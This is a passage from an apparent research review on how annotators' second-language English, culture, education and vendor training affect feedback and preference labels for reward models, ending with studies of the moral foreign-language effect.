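Annotators in one pool also differed in what they valued. *HelpSteer3* includes three comments on a response about "tourism marriage", a long list of facts about weddings abroad. One annotator praised the effort to make sense of a vague prompt. Another complained that some of the points were generic and unnecessary. The third rated the response perfectly helpful because of its many details. All three comments are in fluent English, and the disagreement about wordiness has no visible connection to proficiency.

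Multilingual annotators seem to have mentioned correctness and verbosity less often mostly because they wrote less. Wang and colleagues offer this explanation, and a rough calculation supports it. If the listed words were spread evenly through the General justifications, cutting those justifications from 228 to 144 characters would reduce the share that mention correctness to 1 − (1 − 0.494)^(144/228), or about 35%. The same calculation gives 21% for verbosity. The actual Multilingual figures are 42% and 22%, so the Multilingual justifications mentioned correctness more often than expected for their length. Perhaps people who write less keep the most important point and drop the others.

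The word lists are also a crude measure. Wang and colleagues chose the words from the 500 most frequent in annotators' justifications, and they note that this method misses many relevant comments. For example, "this is not true" is about correctness but contains no listed word. Second-language writers may use different words for the same judgement, and the count would then understate how often they discussed it. The verbosity list includes both "thorough" and "verbose", so the count doesn't distinguish annotators who liked long answers from those who disliked them.

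### Hedged preferences

The Multilingual pool's preference labels were milder too. The combined score for a pair in that pool was most often near zero, whereas in the other three pools it was most often near −2 or +2, meaning one response was clearly better.

A combined score of zero means that the annotators' scores nearly cancelled, as when two slightly preferred the first response and one slightly preferred the second. Agreement was somewhat lower in the Multilingual pool, with a weighted kappa of 0.857 against about 0.895 in the others (1 is perfect agreement). But kappa tends to fall when scores are bunched together, even if annotators differ by the same number of points, so the lower figure is weak evidence that Multilingual annotators read less carefully.

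A pool of annotators that often gives mild or conflicting scores has less influence on the reward model than its number of pairs would suggest. NVIDIA did not train the reward model on pairs with a combined score of zero, and for the rest it used a version of the Bradley-Terry loss that gives stronger preferences more weight. If second-language annotators are more cautious about calling a response "much better", their preferences would count for less in the trained model, even if they chose the better response just as often.

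### Easier prompts, a different vendor or a second language

NVIDIA's researchers read a sample of the Multilingual feedback and concluded that the prompts were often straightforward. Annotators had few facts to check and so had less to write. Code annotators could point to specific faults in a program, and they wrote the most on average, which fits this explanation.

Wang and colleagues suggest two explanations for the mild preferences. Scale AI may have trained its annotators, deliberately or not, to give strong judgements, while Translated did not. Alternatively, the Multilingual prompts may have been easier, making the two responses closer in quality. These prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of users' ChatGPT conversations from before April 2023. Models were weaker then, especially outside English, and users may have kept their questions simple.

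The Code prompts also came from ShareGPT, yet Code annotators wrote long comments and gave strong preferences, so an old source of prompts doesn't by itself lead to short comments or mild preferences. The researchers' explanation could still be right, because people may have asked ChatGPT hard programming questions in English but only simple questions in Indonesian.

Writing in a second language could also shorten comments, because each English sentence takes more effort and the rule against grammar errors makes long sentences riskier. Multilingual annotators had the extra task of reading a response in one language and explaining its faults in another. Even a bilingual person may find it tiresome to describe an awkward Japanese phrase in English, and may just call it unnatural.

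The Code pool is some evidence against a large effect of this kind. Its annotators wrote the longest comments of any pool, and almost two-thirds of them were outside the six mainly English-speaking countries. This evidence is limited because code gives annotators so much to discuss. Annotators outside those countries may have written less than annotators in them would have about the same program, even though the pool's average was high.

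In HelpSteer3, edits to Multilingual responses shortened them by 91 characters on average, while edits to Code responses lengthened them by 782. The Multilingual editors worked in the language of the response, which they presumably knew well, so weak English probably doesn't explain the shortening. But some of them may have replaced answers written in the wrong language, and translating English into Chinese greatly reduces the number of characters.

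The published averages cannot separate these explanations because the Multilingual pool differed from the others in vendor, prompts, response language and annotator location. More data of the same kind would only make the estimate of the combined difference more precise.

An experiment could separate the effect of the language annotators write in from the effects of the prompts and the vendor's training. A developer could use one set of responses and one vendor, test every annotator's English, and randomly assign each person to comment on some responses in English and others in their first language. If the same people wrote longer or more detailed comments in their first language, the language of writing would be the likely cause. If their comments were equally brief in both languages, the prompts or the vendor's training would be the more likely cause. Because some languages need more characters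 than others to say the same thing, the researchers would have to compare the number of distinct points made, or translate all the comments into one language first.

The existing comments might allow a cheaper check. Because several people judged each pair, some Multilingual pairs probably have comments from both native and second-language writers of English. If Translated recorded its annotators' first languages, NVIDIA could compare the two groups' comments on the same responses, written for the same vendor under the same rules. Comment length in this pool had a standard deviation of 110 characters, so distinguishing an average difference of 30 characters from chance would take about 100 independent comments from each group.

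### How far instructions set length

Justifications in HelpSteer2, NVIDIA's previous dataset in the series, averaged 483 characters, more than twice the HelpSteer3 average of 215. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the guidelines, since HelpSteer2 did not limit annotators to one or two sentences.

The average justification in HelpSteer2 was 2.1 times as long as in HelpSteer3's General pool, where it was 1.6 times as long as in the Multilingual pool. A typical HelpSteer2 justification had about 80 words, which would have exceeded the later 50-word limit. That limit is a very plausible main cause of the difference between the two projects, although this is not a controlled experiment, because the prompts and annotators also changed. Response length doesn't explain the difference, because HelpSteer2's responses were slightly shorter than HelpSteer3's.

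Longer comments also covered more subjects. In HelpSteer2, 68% of justifications mentioned correctness and 47% mentioned verbosity, compared with 49% and 31% in HelpSteer3. The HelpSteer2 annotators may have mentioned verbosity more often because their guidelines left more room for it, not because they cared more about it.

HelpSteer2's preference labels were nevertheless mild, with combined scores that peaked near zero like those of the Multilingual pool. HelpSteer2 contains only English prompts, so mild preferences can arise without a multilingual pool. They can accompany both long and short comments.

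A length limit can also affect a model trained on the comments. NVIDIA trained a feedback model to imitate HelpSteer3 annotators, and it wrote only a fraction as much as another model that the team only prompted for feedback. The trained model's brevity came at least partly from a rule in the guidelines, so it can't be attributed to the annotators alone.

### Writing skill as a sign of judgement

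Short or simple comments would matter more if they came from people who judged badly. Anthropic's researchers guessed in 2022 that good writers would be better judges, and developers of crowdsourcing systems had tried a similar idea earlier. *Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2018) describes a system in which online workers who disagree about an answer debate it in a chat window. The researchers needed careful workers and tried selecting them by how complex their written justifications were.

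They took the idea from Drapeau and colleagues, whose earlier system, MicroTalk, had workers read one another's arguments. The measure was the Flesch-Kincaid grade, which estimates the years of American schooling a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The proposal was to keep "discerning workers", those whose justifications scored above the median.

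The formula counts only words, sentences and syllables. In the earlier example about ice, the plain density answer scores at about grade 7 and the formal version at about grade 12. A filter using these scores would favour the author of the formal version, although both answers give the same explanation. It could also exclude second-language writers who understand the subject well but write simply.

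Chen and colleagues tried the filter in pilot tests on relation extraction, where workers decided whether a sentence supported the claim that a person had lived in a certain place. The rules were strict. For example, workers could infer that a national official lives in the country, but not that a city official lives in the city. The filter had limited effect on quality and greatly reduced the number of available workers.

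The researchers then replaced it with better training. Workers learned the rules one at a time, answered practice questions with feedback, and had to pass a quiz to continue. They also practised recognising good justifications. After this change, the researchers found no significant correlation between the complexity of workers' justifications and the accuracy of their answers before any debate.

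This result weakens the case for choosing annotators by the sophistication of their prose, but it doesn't show that writing and judgement are unrelated. The main experiments on this task had only 50 workers, so a correlation had to exceed about 0.28 to be significant. Most workers answered just seven or eight of the questions, which made their accuracy scores imprecise. The quiz had also removed the weakest workers, which makes any remaining relationship harder to detect. Finally, the task had correct answers, whereas comparing two polite emails depends much more on taste.

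Training may also have changed the relationship. Before training, a complex justification might have been a sign that a worker had read the rules. Once everyone had learned the rules, complexity might have reflected little more than writing style. If so, developers who train their annotators well have less to gain from selecting good writers.

The content of an argument did help other workers. Reading one prewritten justification raised workers' average accuracy by 6.8 percentage points, while debating with a partner raised it by 16.7 points. In the debates, workers could ask what their partner meant and respond to specific errors. An annotator's comment in a training dataset is more like the prewritten justification, because nobody can ask its author to clarify an ambiguous phrase.

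HelpSteer3 reports poor judgement by some editors, which the researchers suspected came from incentives rather than language. Early in the project, these editors ignored the feedback and changed whatever they thought needed changing. NVIDIA's team inspected the disagreements and found that the feedback writers were right much more often than the editors. The faulty edits shortened responses by 122 characters on average, while good edits lengthened them by 33.

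The team's explanation for the faulty edits was that admitting a serious fault would have given editors more work, while people who wrote feedback had no such reason to overlook one. Deleting text is also easier than writing it. A developer who saw only the quality of the edits and the annotators' countries could easily have blamed the editors' English, because 44% of editors for General tasks were in Mexico, compared with 3% of the people who wrote General feedback. But the published figures don't show who made the faulty edits.

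### Personal habits in annotators' text

Annotators may be identifiable from their writing, even if it reveals little about their judgement. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied MultiNLI, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, three datasets used to train and test language understanding. Crowd workers wrote questions or sentences for all three, and a small number of workers wrote a large share of them.

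The researchers gave a model each author's identifier along with the text, and its performance improved. An identifier contains no information about language or the world, so the model must have been using regularities in how particular people wrote their examples. Models could also recognise the most productive authors from the text alone. Models often performed worse on examples by people who had written none of the training data. The researchers recommended having different people write the training and test examples.

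These datasets contain questions and sentences rather than comments on a chatbot's answers, and the study did not measure proficiency, but the same problem could easily arise with written comments. If one prolific annotator nearly always writes "lacks depth" about answers they reject, a model trained on the comments may learn to criticise answers with that phrase, and a test that includes the same annotator's comments will make the habit look like good judgement. HelpSteer3 has thousands of annotators, so one person is less likely to dominate, but its set phrases give them all some of the same habits.

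### Less fluent prompts

Annotators' English can also enter training through the prompts they write. Annotators or volunteers wrote many of the prompts for InstructGPT, OpenAssistant and Anthropic's 2022 dataset. HelpSteer3 doesn't provide evidence about this effect, because its prompts came from people using chatbots for their own purposes.

Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, measured how a prompt's fluency affects the response. They collected real requests for help with writing, such as summarising a text or drafting a message, and used a language model to translate the Chinese ones into English at different levels of skill. The resulting dataset, FABLE, has 190,911 versions. They ran a random sample of 5,000 through 34 open-weight models.

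They controlled five qualities of each translation, each on a scale from 1 to 4: content (relevance and development of ideas), organisation (order and coherence), vocabulary, language use (mainly grammar) and mechanics (including spelling and punctuation). The scale comes from a standard method for marking essays by learners of English. Human reviewers gave 100 of the translations an average of 4.13 out of 5 for preserving the original meaning.

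Models made few spelling and grammar errors even when responding to prompts full of them. But prompts with weaker content, organisation or vocabulary led to responses that were weaker in the same respects. A person who asks for a cover letter in disorganised English will probably receive correct sentences, but the letter may be less well organised than one a more skilled writer would receive.

The responses to less fluent prompts were also somewhat worse overall. Each point on one of the prompt scales went with a response rated 0.04 to 0.14 points higher in quality, on a five-point scale. If the relationship is linear, responses to prompts at the top of one of those scales would score 0.12 to 0.42 points higher than responses to prompts at the bottom. For comparison, a model with ten times as many parameters scored about 0.21 points higher.

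Content and mechanics had the largest effects, but the effect of content may reflect missing information rather than poor English. The instructions for making the translations called for vague, off-topic or insufficient ideas at the lowest content level. Such prompts contain less information about what the user wants, so worse responses are unsurprising even when the English is good. The effect of mechanics is better evidence about language errors. Grammar had a less consistent effect. In a further comparison of prompts with similar meanings, better language use was associated with slightly lower response quality.

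Zhou and colleagues relied on automated judges for their main results. The response-quality judge's scores correlated at 0.55 with the average human score on 100 responses, so the judge captured only part of what people value. A model wrote the less fluent prompts, so they may not resemble what Chinese speakers of modest proficiency would write, let alone speakers of Arabic or Spanish.

The study is about users' prompts, so applying it to annotators requires an inference. If annotators write disorganised prompts, they will tend to get less organised responses to compare. However, both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, and a reward model learns only from the difference between them. If a weak prompt made both responses worse by the same amount, the label would not change. Weak prompts could still have an indirect effect. For example, if most pairs contained no well-organised response,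 the reward model would be trained on few examples of good organisation.

Less fluent prompts could also be useful in training, because many of a chatbot's users write English as a second language and a model trained only on polished prompts may be poorly prepared for them. Zhou and colleagues tested finished models and did not train any on the prompts, so their results do not show whether training on less fluent prompts would narrow the gap in quality or teach a model to write plainer answers.

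## Experiments comparing native speakers, language learners and experts as annotators

Giving different people the same texts to label removes most of the differences that complicate the HelpSteer3 comparison. The experiments that do this mostly use simpler tasks than comparing chatbot answers, and all but two examine only how annotators affect labels.

### Language learners and questions with known answers

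Yoo, Putri and colleagues (2022) tested whether language learners can replace native speakers as annotators in *Rethinking Annotation*. They recruited 36 people who were learning English, Korean or Indonesian and sorted them into basic, intermediate and advanced levels, using test scores for the higher levels and mainly self-reports for the basic one. The learners worked on four tasks with 120 examples each. They classified reviews as positive or negative (sentiment), decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither (inference), marked names in a text, and searched a passage for the answer to a question. One group could use a dictionary, and the other saw a machine translation beside each text.

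| Annotators | Correct out of 10 | Agreement with one another | Minutes per 10 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 8.53 | 0.77 | 4.1 |
| Learners with a dictionary | 7.72 | 0.70 | 6.9 |
| Learners with a translation | 7.31 | 0.67 | 6.5 |

Intermediate and advanced learners were about equally accurate at every level of question difficulty, while basic learners tended to get complex questions wrong. Learners found it easier to label sentiment and identify names than to judge inferences and answer questions about reading passages. Those given a dictionary did better than those given a translation, perhaps because people who have a translation are tempted to skip the original text.

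Majority voting nearly closed the gap between learners and native speakers. Votes among three learners, one from each level, left an average of 21.5 wrong labels out of 120, compared with 19 for votes among native speakers. Native speakers seem to have made mistakes largely on the same questions, while the learners' extra mistakes were mostly scattered, so voting removed many of them. If three native speakers had each been wrong about 15% of the time, independently of one another, a vote would have left only about 7 wrong labels. Three learners who were independently wrong 25% of the time would have left about 19, close to the actual 21.5. This calculation is rough because two of the tasks gave partial credit, but it fits what Yoo and colleagues found when they read the failures. In the sentiment task, most of the examples the learners failed had unreliable reference labels, and in the inference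 task the questions themselves were ambiguous.

The researchers also tested whether training on learners' labels would make a model perform worse. They had too few labels to train on directly, so they measured how often learners gave each label and relabelled 10,000 examples from existing datasets at the same rates. On English sentiment, models trained on simulated learner labels scored 89.1%, compared with 87.6% for those trained on simulated native labels. On Korean inference, the learner-label models scored 71.8%, compared with 74.1% for the native-label models.

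This simulation favors the learners because it distributes their mistakes at random among the examples of each class, whereas real learners probably make more mistakes on idioms, irony and long sentences. The result therefore shows that models tolerate errors at the rate learners make them, but not whether they would tolerate errors concentrated in such examples.

### Labelling a language without knowing it

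In *Building Low-Resource NER Models Using Non-Speaker Annotations*, Tsygankova, Marini and colleagues (2020) had 30 participants mark the names of people, organisations and places in Indonesian, Russian or Hindi text. Some were fluent speakers, but more had never studied the language they annotated. After an hour of training and a short exercise in English, they annotated for two and a half hours. Non-speakers saw the Russian and Hindi text in Latin letters.

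The scores below are F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of an annotator's marks that were right with the share of the names that the annotator found.

| Language | Fluent speakers | Non-speakers | Non-speakers after half an hour | Non-speakers after 2.5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 78.0 | 57.7 | 55.5 | 57.5 |
| Russian | 68.1 | 50.9 | 42.5 | 50.6 |
| Hindi | 82.9 | 42.8 | 24.5 | 41.8 |

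Non-speakers found names by using clues that don't require understanding the language. In Indonesian and Russian, more than 90% of the words they marked began with a capital letter. Hindi has no capitals, so they relied on familiar sounds, as in "paakistaan", and found only a third of the names. With practice, they improved most in Hindi, where they had the most to learn.

Their mistakes were systematic. They marked a narrower range of names than fluent speakers did, and in Hindi they marked mostly countries and famous Western names such as Obama and Twitter. More annotators like them would have missed the same local names.

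Models trained on the non-speakers' Indonesian labels performed about as well as models trained on fluent speakers' labels, but they had twice as much training text. In Russian and Hindi, the models trained on non-speakers' labels were further behind, even though they again had more text. Tsygankova and colleagues doubted that the approach would work for tasks such as inference, where annotators have to understand whole sentences.

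### Crowdworkers and English teachers

Stories and chatbot answers have no answer key, so researchers need another way to compare raters. In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) used 200 stories written by Reddit users and 200 generated from the same prompts by GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. They expected good raters to prefer the human-written stories. Crowdworkers on MTurk and three English teachers scored the stories from 1 to 5 on four qualities. Each cell of the table gives the score for human-written stories first, then the score for GPT-2's stories.

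| Raters | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance to prompt | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers, one story at a time | 3.86–4.00 / 3.94 | 3.92–4.11 / 3.82 | 3.46–3.71 / 3.44 | 3.37–3.73 / 3.42 |
| Crowdworkers, both stories together | 3.83 / 3.82 | 3.83 / 3.39 | 3.49 / 2.70 | 3.48 / 2.99 |
| Teachers, one story at a time | 4.50 / 4.56 | 4.38 / 3.73 | 3.82 / 2.54 | 3.69 / 2.96 |

The ranges in the first row come from three groups of crowdworkers who rated the human-written stories on different days. On some days, GPT-2 looked about as good as the human writers. The teachers rated the human writers clearly higher on everything except grammar, where GPT-2 already did very well. Three more teachers, hired through Upwork, reached the same result.

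Weak English is unlikely to explain the crowdworkers' scores, because everyone in the table's first two rows had qualified as a worker in a mainly English-speaking country. Inattention is a better explanation, since about 42% of ratings across the crowdworker experiments came from people who typically spent less than 40 seconds on a story. The teachers averaged 70 seconds on the human-written stories and 87 on GPT-2's. Most crowdworkers also rated only one or two stories, while the teachers reported needing 10 to 20 to settle on a standard.

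When crowdworkers saw both stories for a prompt together, they could tell them apart, with gaps roughly two-thirds as wide as the teachers'. This is encouraging for RLHF because preference labels come from this kind of comparison, so people whose ratings are unreliable may still give usable preferences. However, GPT-2's stories often wandered away from the prompt, which is easy to spot next to a better story, while two answers from a current model may differ only in one subtle mistake.

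Karpinska and colleagues also repeated the task with equally qualified crowdworkers from countries where English is not the main language. These workers gave the human-written stories lower scores, averaging 3.45 for coherence and 3.25 for relevance. Agreement among them was close to zero, but it was also close to zero in one of the three groups from English-speaking countries.

The researchers recommend restricting such tasks to English-speaking countries, but the lower scores alone don't show worse judgement. A rater who takes half a point off every story still picks the same winner from each pair. Preference labels would change only if these workers marked some kinds of story down more than others, such as stories full of slang. They rated only human-written stories, so the experiment can't show whether they would have noticed GPT-2's faults.

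Two of the teachers met to discuss the 60 stories on which they disagreed most. In one case, a teacher had marked slang down as bad grammar, while the other had accepted it because it suited the prompt. In about 20% of cases, one of the two disagreed with their own earlier score. They resolved their disagreements on 80% of the stories, and still disagreed on the rest because they differed in how strict they were.

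*Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, cites evidence that crowdworkers tend to judge form more than content and find redundancy and usefulness very hard to assess. This evidence offers some help in deciding which judgements need experts. Redundancy and usefulness are both important for reward models because usefulness is close to what developers call helpfulness, and annotators who don't notice redundancy won't penalise a verbose answer.

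### First- and second-language readers of English

Few studies directly compare first- and second-language readers judging chatbot answers, and the closest recent evidence concerns a harder question of grammar and meaning. Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, asked 73 people to read Reddit comments and decide whether "they" referred to a group, to people in general or to one specific person. Seven linguistics students in Zurich, all second-language speakers of English, averaged 80.8%. Native speakers recruited online averaged about 69%, whether or not they claimed expertise in English. One of the students had the highest individual score, 95.7%.

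With only seven students, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.104). The students had also done well in linguistics classes, and two had taken a course on gender and sexuality in English, so they had practice with the distinction the task required. The experiment does show that a group of second-language speakers can at least match a group of native speakers when its members know the subject and take care, and that choosing annotators by first language alone would have excluded the best one.

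Tone may be harder to judge in a second language than meaning. For *TyDiP* (2022), Srinivasan and Choi had bilingual native speakers of nine languages rate the politeness of requests from Wikipedia editors' discussions, both in their first language and in English. The average correlation between two annotators' scores was 0.46 in the first language and 0.36 in English. For Korean speakers, it was 0.60 and 0.34. Tamil speakers were the exception and agreed slightly more in English.

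Personality and schooling can't explain the difference, because each annotator worked in both languages. Very poor English can't explain it either, because everyone had passed a screening test that involved translating requests into English. But the English requests were different from the first-language ones and may have been harder to rate. Annotators also rated only five English requests for every fifteen in their first language, which makes the English correlations noisier.

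In *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026), two annotators per country rated machine-generated stories. The pairs agreed strongly in their own languages. In English, the Chinese pair still agreed fairly well, but the Indonesian and Egyptian pairs agreed much less about fluency and coherence, and the Egyptian pair's correlation on fluency was 0.0. One proposed explanation is that one annotator liked concise, direct English while the other liked more elaborate phrasing. With only two people per country, this difference in taste could be particular to those individuals. If it is common, second-language readers would make style labels noisier rather than shift them all towards formal or wordy prose.

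### Hate speech and social norms

For labelling tasks that require social judgement, the larger studies compare groups of annotators by how closely their labels match existing ones. For *NLPositionality*, Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) collected 16,299 judgements from 1,096 volunteers in 87 countries. The volunteers rated how acceptable everyday actions were or judged whether posts were hate speech, with 300 items in each task. The researchers averaged each group's ratings of each item, then correlated the averages with the original dataset's labels and with the outputs of several models.

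| Compared with | Native English speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry (acceptability labels) | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4 on acceptability | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Dynahate (hate speech labels) | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Rewire API (hate speech detector) | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4 on hate speech | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Perspective API (toxicity detector) | 0.33 | 0.32 |

Santy and colleagues name non-native English speakers among the groups that match datasets and models least. The table supports the direction of that claim, but it has only two language groups, so "least" here only means less than native speakers. The gap between the two groups ranges from 0.24 for Dynahate to almost nothing for Perspective API.

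Part of the gap probably comes from group size. Native speakers supplied about 12 ratings per hate speech post and non-native speakers between 3 and 4, so the non-native average is much noisier. Non-native speakers also agreed less with one another (an alpha of 0.27, against 0.40 among native speakers), which adds more noise. Such noise lowers a correlation even when two groups hold the same views. A standard statistical correction for it, assuming that the ratings were spread evenly over the items, narrows the Dynahate gap from 0.24 to about 0.13 and the Social Chemistry gap from 0.14 to about 0.09.

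Native speakers may match Dynahate's labels better than non-native speakers simply because the labels came from people like them. Most of the dataset's original annotators were native English speakers, and many were British.

### Separating language from country, education and culture

A person who grew up speaking English usually grew up in an English-speaking country, went to school there and learned its ideas of what is rude. In the acceptability task of Santy and colleagues, native English speakers gave 7,338 ratings and residents of English-speaking countries gave 7,315. The two groups matched Social Chemistry equally well, at 0.76. They presumably consist largely of the same people, and the researchers did not try to separate the effects of language and culture. Language itself could also matter, since in some experiments people answered moral dilemmas differently in a second language.

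Culture can produce differences between annotators independently of proficiency. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, had people in Australia, Britain, the United States, Singapore and South Africa judge the same 1,580 English posts for hate speech, and took the majority view of five people in each country. All five countries agreed on only 56.2% of the posts. Australia and Britain agreed on 83.7%, and Singapore and South Africa on 74.0%. Pairs of countries whose cultures differed more, according to an established index, agreed less (a correlation of −0.66 over the ten pairs).

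Some of that disagreement would occur between any two groups of five people. To allow for this, Lee and colleagues repeatedly formed random groups from all the annotators, and these groups agreed more than the countries did on average. The country groups also differed in ways other than culture. English is an official language in Singapore and South Africa but not everyone's first language, and the researchers recruited Singaporeans and Americans on different platforms from the rest.

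The effects of education can also be mistaken for effects of language. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens describe POPQUORN, a dataset of 45,000 annotations from 1,484 people who matched the US population in age, sex and race. The tasks included answering questions about a passage and rating how polite emails were. With the other characteristics held constant, people with a graduate degree scored 0.06 higher in reading accuracy (on a scale from 0 to 1) than people who had finished only high school. They also rated the same emails as 0.14 points less polite on a five-point scale. Age and race predicted both outcomes too.

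Pei and Jurgens did not analyse first language, so POPQUORN does not estimate its effect. But it shows how education could confound a comparison of native speakers and learners. Suppose a developer hires graduates in Manila and a cross-section of the public in Ohio. The graduates' schooling could hide a real disadvantage in reading English, and a stricter view of politeness that came from their education could be mistaken for a Filipino norm. Hartmann's students and crowdworkers differed in much the same way.

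POPQUORN's politeness figures, like the scores in the story experiment, show how high or low people rate. They don't show that the groups would rank two emails differently. A group's stricter ratings would affect preference labels if it disliked something in particular, such as apologetic openings, but not if it were equally strict about every email.

A cleaner design would recruit annotators from one country with the same level of education, test their English, and give them all the same pairs of answers to judge. Another would have bilingual people judge the same answers in both of their languages, as Srinivasan and Choi nearly did. The second design depends on good translation, and translation may alter the quality being studied. When Srinivasan and Choi machine-translated requests into English, GPT-3's accuracy at recognising politeness fell from 70.6% to 66.8%.

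### What lower proficiency costs, by task

Intermediate proficiency seems to be enough for labeling short texts that have a definite answer. A developer who needs reviews labeled as positive or negative can have several learners label each one and take the majority label, which takes longer but loses little accuracy. The same should apply to the easiest chatbot comparisons, such as those in which one answer ignores the question.

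Annotation quality drops sharply once annotators can no longer follow the text, as with basic learners on complex questions and non-speakers in Hindi. Even fairly proficient readers could have this problem with long technical answers. Voting helps less in such cases, because people who can't follow the content may all rely on the same surface clues. The evidence for this is indirect, since the learners read nothing longer than a passage and never compared two long answers.

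Inference falls in between, and its error rates probably overstate how often annotators are wrong. For *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) asked 21 proficient annotators, most of them second-language speakers, to label sentence pairs, explain each choice and rate their confidence from 1 to 6. Five people judged each of 225 pairs, and they were unanimous on only 105. When they split three to two, their average confidence was still 4.67, compared with 5.39 when they all agreed. The researchers conclude that people can hold competing readings with confidence. Without a native group for comparison, the study can't show whether first language affects which reading people choose. But if proficient readers disagree this much, an answer key with one correct label will count some reasonable readings as mistakes.

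Answer keys can also be wrong. Pei and Jurgens checked 50 reading questions on which their annotators had lost marks and found 8 where the reference answer was wrong and the annotators were right.

When first- and second-language annotators judge politeness, offence or style differently, the difference is often a disagreement rather than an error. A reader can misjudge tone by missing an idiom, which better English would fix, but a reader who understands a blunt answer and finds it rude has made no mistake. A developer could tell the two cases apart by asking annotators what a disputed sentence means before asking whether they like it. If they understood it, the difference is one of taste.

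## Moral judgement in a second language

Which answers a person prefers may depend on the language they are reading. In some experiments, people who read a moral dilemma in a second language were more willing to harm one person to save several than people who read it in their first. Psychologists call this the *moral foreign-language effect*. Unlike in most comparisons of native speakers and learners, the researchers drew both groups from the same population and varied only the language of the text, so upbringing and schooling can't easily explain the difference.

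### The footbridge and the switch

In *Your Morals Depend on Language*, Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014) used the footbridge dilemma. An approaching train will kill five people unless the participant pushes a heavy man off a footbridge into its path, which would stop the train but kill him. Pushing him is the *utilitarian* choice, because it leads to the fewest deaths. Refusing is the *deontological* choice, because it follows a rule against killing.

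In the first experiment, 317 people in the United States, South Korea, France and Israel read the dilemma in either their first language or one they had learned later. Overall, 20% of those reading in their first language chose to push the man, compared with 33% of those reading in their second. No Koreans chose to push him when reading in Korean, and 7.5% did when reading in English. Among the 18 people in Israel, the figures were 10% in the first language and 75% in the second. Without the Israeli group, the overall figures were 21% and 31%.

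The second experiment, with 725 students, added the switch dilemma, in which the participant can divert the train onto a track where it will kill one person. Reading in a second language raised the share who chose to push the man from 18% to 44%, but about 80% chose to pull the switch in either language. Native Spanish speakers chose to push more often in English (47%, against 19% in Spanish), and native English speakers did so more often in Spanish (40%, against 18% in English). Because the effect appeared in both directions, the culture associated with one particular language cannot explain it. However, everyone in a classroom worked in the same language and the analysis treated each student as independent, so the result is less certain than it would be with 725 independent participants.

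Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015), in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, found the same pattern among Chinese students reading in English and Italian students reading in English or German.

| Experiment | Pushed: first language | Pushed: second language | Switched: first language | Switched: second language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costa and colleagues, second experiment | 18% | 44% | 81% | 80% |
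| Geipel and colleagues, Italian students | 13% | 40% | 54% | 68% |
| Geipel and colleagues, Chinese students | 10% | 22% | 56% | 57% |

The Italian students' difference on the switch could easily be chance.

### Guessing, emotion and social norms

Random guessing caused by poor comprehension does not explain the results. About 81% of second-language readers would have had to answer at random to raise the footbridge figure from 18% to 44%. That much guessing would also have lowered the switch figure from 81% to about 56%, but it stayed at 80%. Subtler misunderstandings are harder to rule out because participants in this experiment rated their own comprehension.

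Costa and colleagues favoured an explanation based on emotion. People tend to react less strongly to emotional wording in a second language. Pushing a man to his death is more upsetting to imagine than pulling a switch, so weaker emotion should mainly affect the footbridge dilemma.

Geipel and colleagues tested this by asking the Chinese students how upset, worried and sad each dilemma made them. Average distress was 5.38 out of 7 in Chinese and 4.88 in English. But English reduced distress about equally in both dilemmas, and the reduction did not account for the effect of English on judgements about the footbridge. The students rated their distress after deciding, so the ratings may not capture what they felt while making up their minds.

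The researchers proposed instead that a second language makes social and moral rules come to mind less readily. Children mostly learn rules such as "don't push" and "don't steal" in their first language, and there is no familiar rule against pulling switches. In a third study, 72 German speakers judged several dilemmas on a scale from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (obligatory). In one, a person short of money finds a rich stranger's wallet and considers keeping the cash. The average rating for keeping it was 1.90 in German and 2.42 in English. Keeping the money saves nobody, so greater concern for the common good can't explain this result.

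The same study gives only weak support for the claim that the effect depends on breaking a familiar rule. Geipel and colleagues reported no effect for a dilemma about smothering a crying baby to save people in hiding, although smothering the baby also breaks a rule. But the difference was 0.45 points, nearly as large as the 0.52 for the wallet dilemma, and the study was too small to show that language affected some dilemmas more than others.

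Emotion and norms may both be involved. *Using a Foreign Language Changes Medical Judgments of Preventative Care* describes an experiment by Caldwell-Harris and Ayçiçeği-Dinn that measured sweating, a sign of arousal. In a second language, people agreed more with selfish actions, and their arousal differed less between selfish and ethical statements, although their overall arousal rose. Perhaps the strain of using the language overwhelmed the gut feelings that usually guide moral judgement.

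### Separating rules from consequences

Alternatively, a second language might slow people down and make them weigh consequences more carefully. A single answer to the footbridge dilemma can't test this, because a person might choose to push either out of greater concern for the five or out of less reluctance to kill the one.

Hayakawa (2017), in *Why Using a Foreign Language Changes Our Choices*, a dissertation, separated the two with a method called *process dissociation*. Participants judged 20 dilemmas. In ten, harming someone would achieve a greater good, so rules and consequences conflicted. In the other ten, the harm would achieve too little to justify it, such as killing one person to spare five a mild injury, so both considerations opposed it. Two scores follow from how often a person rejected the harm:

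U = (share rejected when both oppose it) − (share rejected when they conflict)

D = (share rejected when they conflict) / (1 − U)

U measures sensitivity to consequences and D measures adherence to rules. For example, someone who rejects causing harm in 90% of the dilemmas where consequences and rules both count against it, and in 60% of those where the two conflict, has a U of 0.30 and a D of 0.86.

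Across six experiments with 1,277 German, English and Spanish speakers, D (concern for moral rules) was 0.24 standard deviations lower in the second language. U (concern for consequences) did not rise in any experiment and fell by 0.25 standard deviations on average. These results count against the idea that people think harder about consequences when reading in a second language. The journal version, *Thinking More or Feeling Less?*, attributes the effect to blunted emotional reactions to breaking rules, but reduced access to the rules would also lower D.

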